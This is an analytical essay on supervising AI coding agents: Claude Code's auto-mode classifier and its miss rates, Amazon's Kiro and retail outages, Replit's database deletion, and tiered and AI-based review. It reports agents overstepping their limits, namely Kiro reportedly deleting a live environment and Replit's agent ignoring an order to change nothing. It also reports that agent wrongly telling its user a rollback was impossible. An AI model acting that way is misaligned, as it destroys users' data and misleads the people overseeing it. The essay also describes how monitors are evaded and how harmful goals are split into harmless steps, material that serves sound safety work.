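Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans it presents. Anthropic takes this as a sign that people scrutinize plans more. Hyrax, a company that sells automated code review, concludes in *Claude Code Goes Auto-Default Aug 14* (2026) that "developers read plans carefully and click through individual prompts reflexively".

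Neither rate measures attention, because even a perfect reviewer will approve nearly everything if few requests are dangerous, as with change boards. The approval rate was 93% in March, so rejections have since fallen from 7% to 3%. Users may have become less attentive, or Claude may have proposed fewer bad actions.

Plans may also need more changes. A plan involves many choices, and a user can dislike any of them without thinking the plan is dangerous. To reject a plan in Claude Code, the user selects "No, keep planning" and then tells Claude what to change. Much of the 39% may therefore be ordinary revisions. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115, and they recommend that tools distinguish rejecting one action from rejecting a whole approach. Anthropic's figure does not separate plans that need a small correction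 from plans the user wants to abandon.

Users could reject about 39% of plans whether they notice nearly all of the problems or only half of them. The first would happen if 40% of plans need changes, and the second if 78% do. The people who choose plan mode may also be more careful than others, or have harder tasks. People plausibly read plans more closely, since there are fewer of them and each one matters more. But to test this, researchers would have to plant a known fault in a plan, as Anthropic did with the commands, and count how many people notice.

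Developers who review an agent's code carefully do not necessarily review its actions carefully. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review. Among the other developers, 67% did so, which is not a significant difference. Developers who knew of security incidents or worrying practices involving agents were more likely to approve actions this way (70%, against 43% of those who knew of none). The survey relies on developers' own reports, but it was done outside Anthropic and its findings are consistent with those of Anthropic's study.

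Many users had already stopped approving every command before auto mode became the default. By June 2026, almost half of the active users of the terminal version had written a rule that let some commands run without approval, and most of these rules allowed almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than a lasting preference, so a user who clicks "don't ask again" may only want the prompts to stop.

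### How often the classifier is wrong

The engineering post from March gives the false alarm rate that the August study lacks. Anthropic ran the classifier on 10,000 real actions from its employees' sessions, and it blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. The first of its two stages, a quick check, blocked 8.5% of the harmless actions, and the second, a slower check in which the model reasons before it answers, cleared most of those. A false alarm usually does little harm, because Claude can try another way.

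Anthropic has published four miss rates, each from a different test:

| Test | Dangerous actions | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| Real "overeager" actions, March | 52 | 17% |
| Artificial attempts to leak data, March | 1,000 | 5.7% |
| Commands planted in the testers' prompts, August | 1,053 | 11% |
| Artificial attacks by Apollo Research, an AI safety company, after improvements to the classifier | Not given | 7% |

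The overeager actions came from sessions in which Claude was trying to help but went further than the user had authorized. They are harder to judge than the planted commands because they are usually related to something the user asked for, while a command planted in a tester's prompt would seldom have had even that much apparent permission. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as authorized. For example, a request to "clean up" a proposed code change does not give permission to overwrite its history.

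*Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026) lists three sources of error in automated approval: poor judgment by the model, too little information about what an action will affect, and unclear authorization. Most of the March misses came from unclear authorization. A more capable model might still make these mistakes if the user's request is ambiguous.

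Anthropic also improved the classifier between March and August, partly in response to Apollo Research's attacks. Chance may account for some of the difference too. The 17% is nine misses out of 52, which is compatible with a true rate of about 9% to 30%, and that range includes the 11% from August. The sample also contains only actions that an employee rejected or somebody flagged later, so it leaves out any overeager actions that nobody noticed.

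These rates don't measure the share of all actions that go wrong, since most actions are harmless. If an agent takes 10,000 actions and ten are dangerous, a classifier with the March error rates lets through about two of the ten and blocks about 40 harmless ones. Whether letting two through is acceptable depends on whether anyone can undo them.

### What experienced users do instead

Users supervise Claude differently as they gain experience. In February 2026, when manual approval was still the default, Anthropic reported that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while people with about 750 sessions did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users. A turn is the work Claude does between a user's request and the point where it stops.

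Anthropic interprets this as a change from approving each step to watching and stepping in when necessary, but The Decoder, a technology news site, wrote that experienced users don't intervene much more often. Anthropic also mentions other possible explanations. Experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more correction, and new users may approve each step only because the default settings required it.

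Most interruptions also seem to be about the quality of the work rather than danger. The most common reason, in 32% of cases, was to give Claude missing technical information or correct it. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% of developers said they step in when an agent misunderstands the task, and 34% said they do so when it is about to run a risky or destructive command.

Interrupting works well if Claude is slowly rewriting the wrong file, because the user can restore the old version. It works badly for a deletion that takes a second, like the one at GitLab in 2017. Users can therefore watch instead of approving each action for two-way doors, but one-way doors still need a check before the action.

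### Objections to replacing the human approver

Anthropic concedes the most serious objection, that a careful person may do better than the classifier. It wrote in a March post that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approves every action by hand, and in August it still advised users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Anthropic argues that few people review that carefully, so auto mode should be compared with the approval that actually takes place. The study's results support this for routine prompts, but the study did not include developers reviewing a few important changes to their own systems.

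Some customers have kept human approval for those changes. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a set of customer stories on Anthropic's website, describes an engineer at the software company Gusto who checks each action by hand when Claude works on live infrastructure. Kai Zhou, an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro, uses auto mode for all his coding but returns to manual review when Claude comments on a colleague's code. At Garner Health, a manager set auto mode not to approve messages to other people. All three kept a person involved where a mistake would be hard to take back or would affect others.

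Asking about fewer actions may also improve each answer. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer who tires and finds that sending more actions for approval can make an agent less safe. Suppose five of an agent's 100 actions are dangerous. A reviewer who checks all 100 and catches 5% of the dangerous ones stops 0.25 on average. If the reviewer checks only 20, including four of the dangerous ones, and catches 17% of those four, the average rises to 0.68. Under 1% of actions appeared irreversible in Anthropic's data, so asking only about those would produce few prompts. But even 17% is a poor catch rate, so each prompt would also have to explain what the action will do.

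Another objection is that a default also applies to everyone who never thought about it, as a developer who had already chosen auto mode points out in *Auto mode becomes the default in Claude Code* (Vonk, 2026). Anthropic shows users a notice the first time, doesn't change settings that an administrator has fixed, and lets users return to manual approval with a keystroke. It also gave large organizations extra time to review the change. Manual approval was also a default, and many people who never thought about it seem to have approved whatever appeared. Still, a user who has never chosen auto mode is less likely to know when to leave it.

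Automated approval can also be hard to understand. Salerno and colleagues cite earlier research showing that commercial agents often make users choose between burdensome manual approval and decisions by a model, with limited transparency and control. Anthropic lets users print the classifier's rules, add their own and see recently blocked actions. In most sessions, however, the reason given for a block is only the name of a rule, such as data exfiltration.

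Regulators might respond to such concerns by requiring a person to approve every action. Anthropic argued in February that this would create friction "without necessarily producing safety benefits". Its August study strengthens that argument, since the testers approved most of the dangerous commands. The argument is weaker against a rule that covers only irreversible actions, because such a rule would not wear people out with a long series of routine prompts.

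Hyrax objects that auto mode moves the burden of review to the finished code. Anthropic reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than under the old default, and that users of auto mode on its business plans submit about 25% more code changes for review. Somebody has to review these changes without having watched Claude make them. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 69% of developers agreed that line-by-line review cannot keep up with the code agents write. Anthropic's post presents the extra output as a benefit but does not measure how well people review it. Reviewing the finished code is also too late to stop a command that deleted a database or sent a message, and the command may leave no trace in the code.

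## Amazon's outages of 2025 and 2026 and the return of two-person review

In December 2025, a service in Amazon's cloud business, AWS, went down after a coding agent reportedly deleted the environment it was working on without a second person's approval. In March 2026, Amazon's retail site failed several times within a week. Amazon disputes much of the reporting on AI's role in these outages, but it says it made peer review mandatory for access to live AWS systems after the December outage. According to internal documents that Business Insider obtained, it also required two people to review changes to its most important retail systems after the March failures.

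### The December outage of Cost Explorer

Cost Explorer, which shows customers what they are spending on AWS, was down for 13 hours in one of AWS's 39 regions, in mainland China. The Financial Times reported the outage in February 2026, citing four people familiar with the matter. According to GeekWire's summary of that report, engineers let Amazon's coding agent Kiro make changes to the system, and Kiro decided it was best to "delete and recreate the environment".

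Engineers delete and rebuild test environments all the time, because software can recreate them from a written description. If a live service depends on the environment, the rebuild may work just as well, but customers have to wait. Neither side reports any permanent loss of data, so if the Financial Times is right, the deletion could be undone, but only slowly.

The Verge's *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent’s mistake* reports that Kiro normally needs two people's approval before it can put a change into service. Nobody stopped it in this case because it had the permissions of the engineer operating it, which a human error had made broader than intended.

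Amazon blames a "misconfigured role", meaning permissions that someone had set up wrongly, and says the same thing could have happened with any tool or by hand. It adds that no customer contacted it about the outage. An AWS spokesperson called the event "brief", according to The Standard, but Amazon's published reply gives no duration. TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* points out that Amazon neither confirms nor denies in the reply that Kiro deleted the environment. The two accounts agree that the engineer's permissions were too broad but disagree about whether the agent's decision was also a cause.

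The Financial Times and Amazon also disagree about the number of outages. The newspaper reported a second AWS outage involving an AI tool, a claim Amazon called "entirely false". A spokesperson then told GeekWire that the second event had taken place elsewhere in Amazon, not at AWS.

Amazon's remedies included "mandatory peer review for production access". The Stack notes that Amazon did not explain who counts as a peer or whether the rule covers an agent's access. It is also unclear whether a colleague reviews each change or only the decision to give someone access. Reviewing access would help catch a role that is too broad, but an engineer who rightly has access could still let an agent delete something without a second person checking the command.

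### The retail outages of March 2026

On March 2, Amazon's retail site showed customers wrong delivery times at checkout. NDTV, citing Business Insider's article on the internal documents, reports that the incident caused about 1.6 million errors and 120,000 lost orders worldwide, and that Amazon's AI assistant Q was partly responsible.

The outage on March 5 was far worse, with 6.3 million lost orders. Roytburg (2026) reports in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* that shoppers could not check out or see their account information and product prices for six hours. Some shoppers presumably came back the next day, so the lasting loss was probably smaller.

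Amazon had a formal process for documenting and approving changes to the live site, but its systems did not enforce it. According to the documents, somebody made the change that caused the March 5 outage without using this process, and one operator could make a far-reaching configuration change alone.

Amazon says that only one of the recent incidents involved an AI tool and that none involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer followed wrong advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon does not give a date, but this was probably the March 2 outage, given the reported role of Q. Amazon says the cause was "unrelated to AI" and that its systems had let an engineer's mistake spread too far. The point about its systems is reasonable, but the claim that the cause was unrelated to AI is hard to accept in full. If the engineer acted on the tool's advice, that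 advice was one of the causes, even if better systems would have contained the damage.

An early draft of a document for a March 10 meeting listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents since the third quarter of 2025. According to the Financial Times, somebody deleted the reference before the meeting. The draft and Amazon's public statement could both be accurate, because AI could contribute to a rise in outages without writing any of the faulty code. NDTV reports that AI had let engineers release more code, which caused problems in the usual reviews. Overloaded reviewers also miss errors in code that people wrote.

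### The 90-day reset

Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president in charge of the systems behind Amazon's retail site, told staff that 90-day rules would add "controlled friction" to changes to the site's most important parts. The rules covered about 335 "Tier-1" systems, whose failure can directly affect customers. Two people had to review an engineer's work before any change. The engineer also had to use an internal tool to document the change and get approval, and an automated system enforced Amazon's central reliability rules. The response also included audits of changes to live systems.

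Amazon chose these systems by blast radius, not by whether a change could be undone. That makes sense for an online shop, which can lose a million orders before anyone reverses a mistake. But requiring two reviewers might not have been enough to prevent the March 5 outage, because whoever made that change skipped the approval process. The requirement helps only if the software blocks changes that the reviewers have not approved.

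The rule is also expensive. Suppose the two reviews cost $400 per change and Amazon loses $10 of profit on each lost order. An outage like the one on March 5, with a reported 6.3 million lost orders, would then cost $63 million, and the reviews would pay for themselves if they prevented one such outage in every 157,500 changes. If each of the 335 systems gets five changes per working day, that is one outage every 94 working days, or between four and five months. The reviews might prevent outages that often during a bad period but not in a normal year, which is a good reason to make the rule temporary. Treadwell promised "more durable solutions", including AI-based safeguards and deterministic ones, which give the same answer every time.

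Sources disagree on whether Amazon added special rules for AI. The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* relays the Financial Times's report that junior and mid-level engineers now needed a senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes. Amazon denied this to Fortune (2026), and said in its own statement that it had not introduced any new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools. Wharton's *Governing AI Agents* nevertheless presents the additional senior reviews as fact. Amazon's denial does not necessarily contradict the reported two-reviewer rule, because that rule covered every change to 335 systems, whether a person or an AI tool wrote it.

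If the reset began around the time of the March 10 meeting, the 90 days ended in early June. Amazon does not appear to have announced whether it dropped, extended or replaced the two-reviewer rule afterward, or how many outages happened in the meantime. Even 90 days without a serious outage would have been weak evidence that the rule worked. If such outages happen at random and average four a year, any given 90-day period has a 37% chance of having none.

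Some later statements hint at the more durable safeguards. In *The CEO of AWS on why Amazon is hiring 11,000 interns*, a mid-2026 Platformer interview, Matt Garman said that teams working mainly with AI were spending more time "babysitting deployments" because the deployment systems had not necessarily caught up, and that Amazon was working on this. Garman runs AWS, not the retail site, but his comment suggests that people were still doing some of the work that Amazon wanted software to do. *One engineer, 50 agents* (Doerrfeld, 2026) reports that Kathy Kam, Kiro's head of engineering, still uses the distinction between one-way and two-way doors to decide which product decisions need more scrutiny.

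### How an agent inherits an exemption from review

The December outage shows a weakness that other companies are likely to share. When an engineer starts an agent on their own computer, the agent often runs commands under the engineer's login. The system that receives a command checks whether that login has permission to run it, but may not be able to tell whether a person or an agent issued it. The agent can therefore do everything the engineer can, including actions that don't need a second person's approval.

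Suppose a company lets three senior engineers change live systems alone, because they have years of experience and sometimes need to fix things at night. The exemption is based on a judgment about those three people. If one of them gives a task to an agent, the agent gets the same exemption, although nobody has judged whether it deserves one.

The agent may also use the exemption much more often. If an engineer uses it 20 times a year and makes a serious mistake once in 1,000 uses, the company can expect one such mistake in 50 years. An agent with the same error rate that uses it 2,000 times a year would make two a year, so an exemption that was reasonable for a person can be reckless for an agent.

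Unneeded permissions can also go unnoticed for years. An engineer whose role includes the right to delete a live environment may never think of using it, but an agent searching for any way to finish its task might.

AWS told The Stack that Kiro asks for authorization before every action by default, and that users choose which actions it may take. These controls do not replace a second reviewer, because the person who answers the prompt is usually the person who gave the agent the task. Separation of duties would require someone else to approve the change. The operator may also have turned the prompts off, or may approve them without reading, as most of Anthropic's testers did with dangerous commands.

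A better solution is to give the agent its own login with narrower permissions. *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026) describes how one of Kiro's own teams does this. When an alarm goes off, an agent investigates using accounts that can read AWS systems but not change them. Each session gets limited credentials, and the system refuses requests for administrator access. About 97% of the agent's tool calls only read information, so the restriction rarely interferes with its work. The agent can also draft a fix, but a person has to review it.

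In one case, an alarm sounded at 2:33 on a Sunday morning, and the agent posted a diagnosis less than 14 minutes later. The engineer on call only had to read it and decide what to do. This division of work is sensible because a wrong diagnosis does no damage until somebody acts on it.

But a tired engineer may well act on the agent's advice. In the March incident that Amazon describes, a person followed the AI tool's advice, so the tool did not need permission to change anything. Read-only access does not prevent this kind of failure. Somarouthu's team links each of the agent's claims to the query that produced it, so the engineer can check the evidence. The agent also corrects documentation that has misled it. Both measures would have helped against an outdated wiki if somebody had noticed that the advice was wrong.

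### The deletion of a Replit customer's database

TechTarget mentions an earlier incident involving an agent from Replit, whose tools let people build software by describing what they want. In July 2025, the agent deleted the live database of Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software company founders. By Lemkin's account, the database held records on more than 1,200 executives and almost 1,200 companies. Lemkin had told the agent to make no more changes without permission, but the agent was still technically able to change the database and did so.

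The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible. Lemkin tried one and it worked, so the deletion was a two-way door. A customer who believed the agent might have started rebuilding the records by hand or given up on them, which could have made the incident worse. An agent's opinion on whether its action can be undone is not reliable enough to replace trying the restore.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologized and announced that Replit would automatically separate customers' development databases from the ones their live applications use. Replit also began work on a mode in which customers could plan with the agent without letting it change anything. The separation is the stronger protection because it works even if the agent ignores its instructions.

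Kiro reportedly inherited an experienced engineer's exemption, whereas Replit's product gave Lemkin's agent access to live data by design. In both cases, the agent could delete something important without anyone else's approval, and the people involved found out afterwards.

A solo developer may have no second person to ask for a review. Nolan (2026), in *An AI agent destroyed this coder’s entire database*, describes how the engineer Alexey Grigorev let Claude Code update a website. Because of a setup mistake on a new laptop, the software could not distinguish the live system from duplicates that were safe to delete, so it erased the live system, including a database with years of course data. AWS support staff helped Grigorev recover the data. He wrote that he had removed safety checks by letting the agent both prepare and carry out the changes. Someone who works alone can restore some of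 this protection by having the agent prepare the commands and running the destructive ones themselves, ideally after a break.

### Whether to blame the AI or the access rules

One way to weigh the two explanations is to ask what a better AI or stricter access rules would have changed in each case. The table assumes the reported facts are correct.

| Incident | With a better AI | With stricter access rules |
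|---|---|---|
| Cost Explorer, December 2025 | The agent might have found a repair that kept the service running | A second person would have had to approve the deletion |
| Advice from an old wiki, March 2026 | The tool might have noticed that the page was outdated | The engineer's mistake would have done less damage |
| Retail outage, March 5, 2026 | Probably no difference | The system would have blocked a change without approval |
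| Replit, July 2025 | The agent would have obeyed the order to change nothing | The agent could not have reached the live database |

Companies that want fewer outages should start with stricter access rules, which would have helped in all four cases and can be tested in advance. A company can try a forbidden command and see whether the system refuses it, but testing whether an agent will ever choose a bad repair is much harder. Kyler Middleton, an engineer at the healthcare technology company Veradigm, told TechTarget that engineers should generally not be able to run commands on live systems, and that nobody should have that much access without peer review, "AI or not".

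Amazon's argument that the same mistake could happen with any developer tool is true of the excessive permissions but not of the decision to delete the environment. An ordinary program deletes an environment only if somebody tells it to, whereas Kiro reportedly chose to do so itself. Excessive permissions are more dangerous when a tool makes its own plans. Andrew Cornwall, an analyst at Forrester, told TechTarget that AI guardrails are "suggestions rather than hard boundaries". Lemkin's order to change nothing was a suggestion in this sense, while a separate database is a hard boundary.

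Wharton's article puts more of the blame on the AI. It argues that language models predict text without understanding the consequences of their actions, and cites benchmark results in which the best models solved only about 42–46% of realistic programming problems. Those results are out of date, because models have improved a great deal since early 2026. The argument also fits the March incident poorly. A new employee who trusted an outdated wiki page could have given the same wrong advice, and a more capable model would still need a way to detect that the page was outdated.

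A third possible cause is pressure to use AI and work faster. TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools* reports, again citing the Financial Times's sources, that Amazon wanted 80% of its developers to use AI tools at least once a week. One Amazon engineer told Nolan that people were relying on AI so much that "they stop reviewing the code altogether". In a survey of 1,100 developers by SonarSource, which sells a tool for checking code, 96% said they did not fully trust AI-generated code to work correctly, but only 48% always checked it before adding it to their project. These developers evidently knew about the risk, so more warnings would probably help little.

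In October 2026, Amazon revised its official description of the software engineer's role. In *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer*, Terkowitz (2026) explains that the outcome matters most, not which tools an engineer uses. Bishop (2026), in *Amazon rewrites its software engineering playbook*, reports that the new guidelines put results for customers ahead of how much engineers use AI. The change may reduce the pressure to hand work to an agent just to be seen using one, but it does not limit what the agent can do once it has an engineer's login.

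## Whether tiered approval carries over to AI-generated plans

Designers of AI agents have begun to borrow the approval tiers that organizations use for people. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), for example, describes three tiers. The agent carries out low-risk, reversible steps such as web searches without asking. For medium-risk steps, it notifies the user and allows a short time, such as 30 seconds, to cancel. It waits for approval before taking high-risk, irreversible or expensive steps.

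In organizations, tiers like these rely on four conditions:

- Somebody other than the proposer can check whether an action is in the right tier.
- Requests arrive slowly enough for people to read them.
- Reviewers don't make the same mistakes as the proposer.
- Reviewers can judge each action without knowing the rest of the plan.

All four conditions are harder to meet when an AI writes the plan, though people don't always meet them either. At Minot, for instance, several crews relied on the same wrong schedule.

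### Moving a customer database

Suppose an online shop asks an agent to move its customer database to a newer system. The agent proposes four steps, and a different person reviews each one.

| Step | Judged alone | Judged as part of the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the database | Harmless, since the original stays the same | Every later step relies on the copy being complete |
| Switch the website to the copy | A two-way door, since switching back takes a minute | New orders exist only in the copy |
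| Notify customers | A one-way door, but the message is accurate | Switching back would now require a second message |
| Delete the original | A one-way door, but a copy exists | The copy is now the only version |

The switch starts as a two-way door but gradually stops being one as new orders come in. If the shop gets 100 orders an hour, switching back after five minutes means entering about eight orders again by hand, which takes about a quarter of an hour at two minutes each. After three days there are 7,200 such orders, which would take 240 hours, but the switch still has the same label. The shop could avoid this by continuously sending new orders back to the original database, but only if somebody adds that step to the plan.

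Suppose the copy leaves out closed accounts, which the shop needs only for its yearly tax return. The website works normally for a week, so nobody notices. The person reviewing the deletion learns, correctly, that a copy exists and that no program has used the original since the switch, so the deletion looks like routine cleanup. All four reviewers could do their jobs reasonably well and the shop would still lose the accounts, because none of them had to ask whether the copy was complete enough to replace the original.

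An attacker can use the same weakness on purpose. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a Google DeepMind proposal, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) warn that someone can split a harmful goal into parts that each look harmless. Copying a database to a new server, changing who may log in and deleting the original are each ordinary maintenance, but together they can give an outsider the only copy of a company's customer records.

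*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) reviews 89 sources on how agents get permission to act. It lists how to limit the combined effect of permitted actions as one of the two main unsolved problems. It still favors deciding on every action over granting broad trust at the start, because an agent's plan can change after it reads a malicious web page. Checking each action is therefore necessary, but it doesn't replace reviewing the whole plan.

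### Who can check the label

An AI planner that labels its own steps as reversible or irreversible has the same conflict of interest as a team that labels its own decisions. The labels can be wrong even without dishonesty. For example, the planner may describe deleting an old database as "retire unused storage" because it assumes nobody needs the data.

*Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) argues that reversibility is a property of the action, regardless of who authorizes it. If so, a colleague or a program can check the label without trusting the planner. This works well for a command that always erases files permanently, but less well for the switch, whose label depends on how many orders have arrived and whether anything sends them back to the original. Whoever checks that label needs current information about the system as well as a list of tools.

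Some one-way doors are also hard to anticipate. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) lists as an open question how an agent should recognize consequential actions that the user did not specify in advance. Surapani and colleagues propose that software check each tool call when the agent makes it. The check can then use the actual command and its target, which are better evidence than the planner's description. But it happens late, when the shop may already have notified its customers.

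### How many steps people can review

Suppose a company's agents write 200 plans a day with 12 steps each, or 2,400 steps. At one minute per step, reviewing them takes 40 hours a day, the full-time work of five people. By comparison, the average firm in the FCA's study made about 140 changes per working day. One minute is also far too short to check whether a database copy is complete.

Tiering reduces review time. If 48 of the steps are one-way doors, a person can spend ten minutes on each and finish in eight hours. That is a fifth of the time it would take to review every step, and each risky step gets ten times as much attention.

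But a person or program first has to identify the 48 one-way steps. If 5% are missed, about 2.4 a day run without review, or 600 in a year of 250 working days. The models that Zheng and colleagues tested on websites missed far more than 5%.

Most of the 600 steps would do no harm, because most one-way steps contain no serious error. If 2% contain one, the sorter lets through 12 serious errors a year. A reviewer who catches half of the serious errors in the other one-way steps would miss about 114 a year. At these rates, the company would gain more from better reviews than from a better sorter, although the steps that the sorter misses may be unusually dangerous ones whose descriptions look harmless.

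False alarms can also cancel much of the time saved. If the sorter wrongly flags 5% of the 2,352 reversible steps, the reviewer gets about 118 more requests, and daily review time rises from eight hours to more than 27.

Even without false alarms, eight hours of review would fill one reviewer's day. Any busier day would leave a backlog, and the reviewer would be tempted to spend five minutes on each step instead of ten. *HAIF* (2026), a framework for teams of people and AI, therefore recommends budgeting time to check AI output, as for any other work, and recording error rates and how often reviewers accept bad output. It warns that organizations under pressure to produce more tend to keep delegating more to AI.

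*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) concludes from companies' own reports that approving actions individually is starting to work less well. It cites Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which found that more autonomous agents are harder to oversee casually and give users a reason to oversee them less. It also cites Google DeepMind's work on attacks designed to tire reviewers out or show them harmless-looking summaries. If a company has only enough reviewers for an average day, an attacker could overwhelm them by generating extra approval requests.

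The company also has to check the steps that nobody reviews, as Deming's factories did with uninspected parts. But a random sample of 50 of these steps a day would include a one-way step that the sorter missed only about once every 20 working days. The company could measure the sorter's miss rate much sooner by planting a few known one-way steps and counting how many the sorter flags.

### Shared errors among AI reviewers

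A company without enough human reviewers may use a second AI model to check the planner's work. This check helps more the more the two models' mistakes differ, just as a second nurse's check helps less if the first nurse has already announced the answer.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models make the same mistake. It compared how 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with one correct and three wrong answers. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third expected by chance. Among 349 models answering different questions, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% expected by chance.

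Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade the others, the grades usually overstated the accuracy of models weaker than the grader, because a wrong answer counted as correct if the grader had made the same mistake.

If a planner and a reviewer each choose wrongly 10% of the time and their errors are unrelated, both are wrong in 1% of cases. The reviewer approves the planner's mistake only if it makes the same one. This happens in 0.33% of cases if there are three equally likely wrong answers, and in 0.6% if the two models choose the same wrong answer 60% of the time when both are wrong. The true figure is probably higher, because both models are likely to get hard questions wrong.

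Better models can still let fewer errors through. If two models were each wrong only 5% of the time but agreed on 90% of their shared failures, the rate of undetected errors would fall to about 0.2%. The finding is no reason to choose weaker models, but a company shouldn't count a second strong model as a fully separate check.

The study used exam questions and job applications, not plans, and its models are now old. Later studies suggest that the problem remains. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested ten AI judges and found an average correlation of 0.21 between their errors. They conclude that the ten provide about as much information as 3.5 independent judges. The standard formula for averaging correlated errors gives the same result:

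10 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.21) ≈ 3.5.

With this correlation, even a thousand judges would be worth fewer than five independent ones. The correlation was even higher among the most accurate judges, including those from different companies. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports a similar result for a panel from seven model families that judged how pairs of sentences were logically related.

Reviewing a plan also involves predicting its consequences. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. These correlations are high at least partly because the study measured each error as the gap between the forecast and what happened, so a surprising event makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction. Two people who answered 50% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors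 by this measure. Some of the correlation may come from shared training, but we can't tell how much from these figures alone.

Using a different kind of AI may not solve the problem either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models and decision models, another kind of AI judge, made many of the same errors, though it tested only two decision models. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) warns that checks based on disagreement miss errors that models consistently share, because there is no contradiction to detect.

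Two programming experiments are closer to the work agents do. In one, described in Ghanem's *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), Ron, Baudry and Monperrus had five coding agents write 48 versions of the same program. The versions often failed together, especially where the specification was hard or ambiguous. Still, taking the majority result of three versions reduced the average number of failures from about 387 to 131. In the other experiment, Nogueira and colleagues combined five programs and got less than half the improvement they would have seen if the programs had failed independently. Different models are therefore worth using, but a company should expect less benefit than multiplying their error rates would suggest.

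### Measuring independence for each pair

Ghanem, a computer scientist at Keele University, argues that organizations should measure independence instead of assuming it because different companies built the models. The measure, written ρ, applies to one pair of models at a time:

ρ = (reviewer's miss rate on the planner's own errors) ÷ (reviewer's miss rate on errors planted independently).

A value of 1 means the reviewer is as good at finding the planner's errors as it is at finding anyone else's. A higher value means the reviewer and the planner tend to make the same mistakes.

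For example, suppose half of a company's plans are easy and half are hard. The planner makes a serious error in 1% of the easy plans and 9% of the hard ones. The reviewer misses 2% of errors in easy plans and 18% in hard ones. If the company plants errors equally in both kinds, the reviewer misses 10% of them. But 90% of the planner's own errors are in hard plans, so the reviewer misses 16.4% of the planner's errors overall, and ρ is 16.4/10, or 1.64.

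Ghanem builds on a 1985 model by Eckhardt and Lee, in which the chance that a flawed plan gets through is

average error rate × average miss rate + covariance.

The covariance is positive when the planner and the reviewer have trouble with the same plans. In the example, the multiplication gives 0.5% and the covariance adds 0.32%. With 200 plans a day, about 1.6 flawed plans get through instead of 1. This can happen even if the two models share no training, since some plans are hard for everyone. Ghanem expects shared training to make it worse, but presents this as a hypothesis and reports no new experiment.

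To use the measure, a company needs realistic planted errors and has to repeat the test whenever it changes either model. Ghanem would also apply the test to people, since seeing the AI's verdict first can prime them.

### Ghanem's rule for assigning autonomy

Ghanem's framework covers AI systems that write, defend and attack software. It sorts their actions by five criteria: how much harm an error would do, whether the action can be undone, whether a person has time to review it, whether an independent check exists, and whether an attacker could influence the inputs. Reversibility is the most important criterion because it "converts an error into a cost".

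| What the AI may do | When |
|---|---|
| Act without supervision | Undo is fast and automatic, little harm is possible, an independent check exists, and attackers have little influence |
| Act within limits that a person set in advance | The action is reversible or independently checkable and there is no time for review, or it meets all but one of the conditions above |
| Act after a person approves | Serious harm is possible or undo is difficult, and there is time for an informed review |
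| Only advise | No good independent check exists, and either serious harm is possible or attackers could influence the inputs |

People always decide some matters, such as what the software should do, what limits the AI works within and whether to turn off a safeguard.

In the database plan, the agent could copy the records on its own within preset limits. It could also make the switch on its own while new orders still reach the original database, if someone has tested switching back. The message and the deletion would need approval. If no program could check that the copy was complete, the agent could only recommend the deletion.

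Ghanem writes that actions within preset limits should be reversible, but the rule questionably allows an irreversible action if an independent check exists and there is no time for review. For instance, a program might correctly confirm that a file is infected, and the agent could then erase the only copy. Ghanem's text is safer than the rule because it would deny the agent any urgent action outside its limits. Ghanem also lets each organization define "low" and "high", so two companies could follow the rule and treat the same deletion differently.

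### Google DeepMind's rules for delegation

Tomašev and colleagues consider longer chains, in which one agent gives parts of a task to other agents or people. They list reversibility among 11 characteristics of a task, along with its complexity, cost and importance. If a reversible part fails, the system may automatically give it to another agent. If an important irreversible part fails, the system must stop or call a person. Either response limits further damage but cannot undo the failure, so Tomašev and colleagues also require explicit confirmation before irreversible actions.

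One proposal for long chains of agents is the "liability firebreak", a point where an agent must either accept full liability for everything further down the chain or stop and ask the person for fresh authority. If the agent accepts liability, a company or an insurer would in practice have to cover any damages, since the agent has no money to pay them. If it stops, a person has to look at the task again, ideally just before an irreversible step.

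They also recommend splitting a task until somebody can verify the result of each part. Splitting makes each part easier to check but can make the whole task harder to judge. In the database plan, a program could easily verify that each command ran without an error, and the shop would still lose its closed accounts. Their warning that a harmful goal can be split into harmless parts applies here too. They have not tested the framework.

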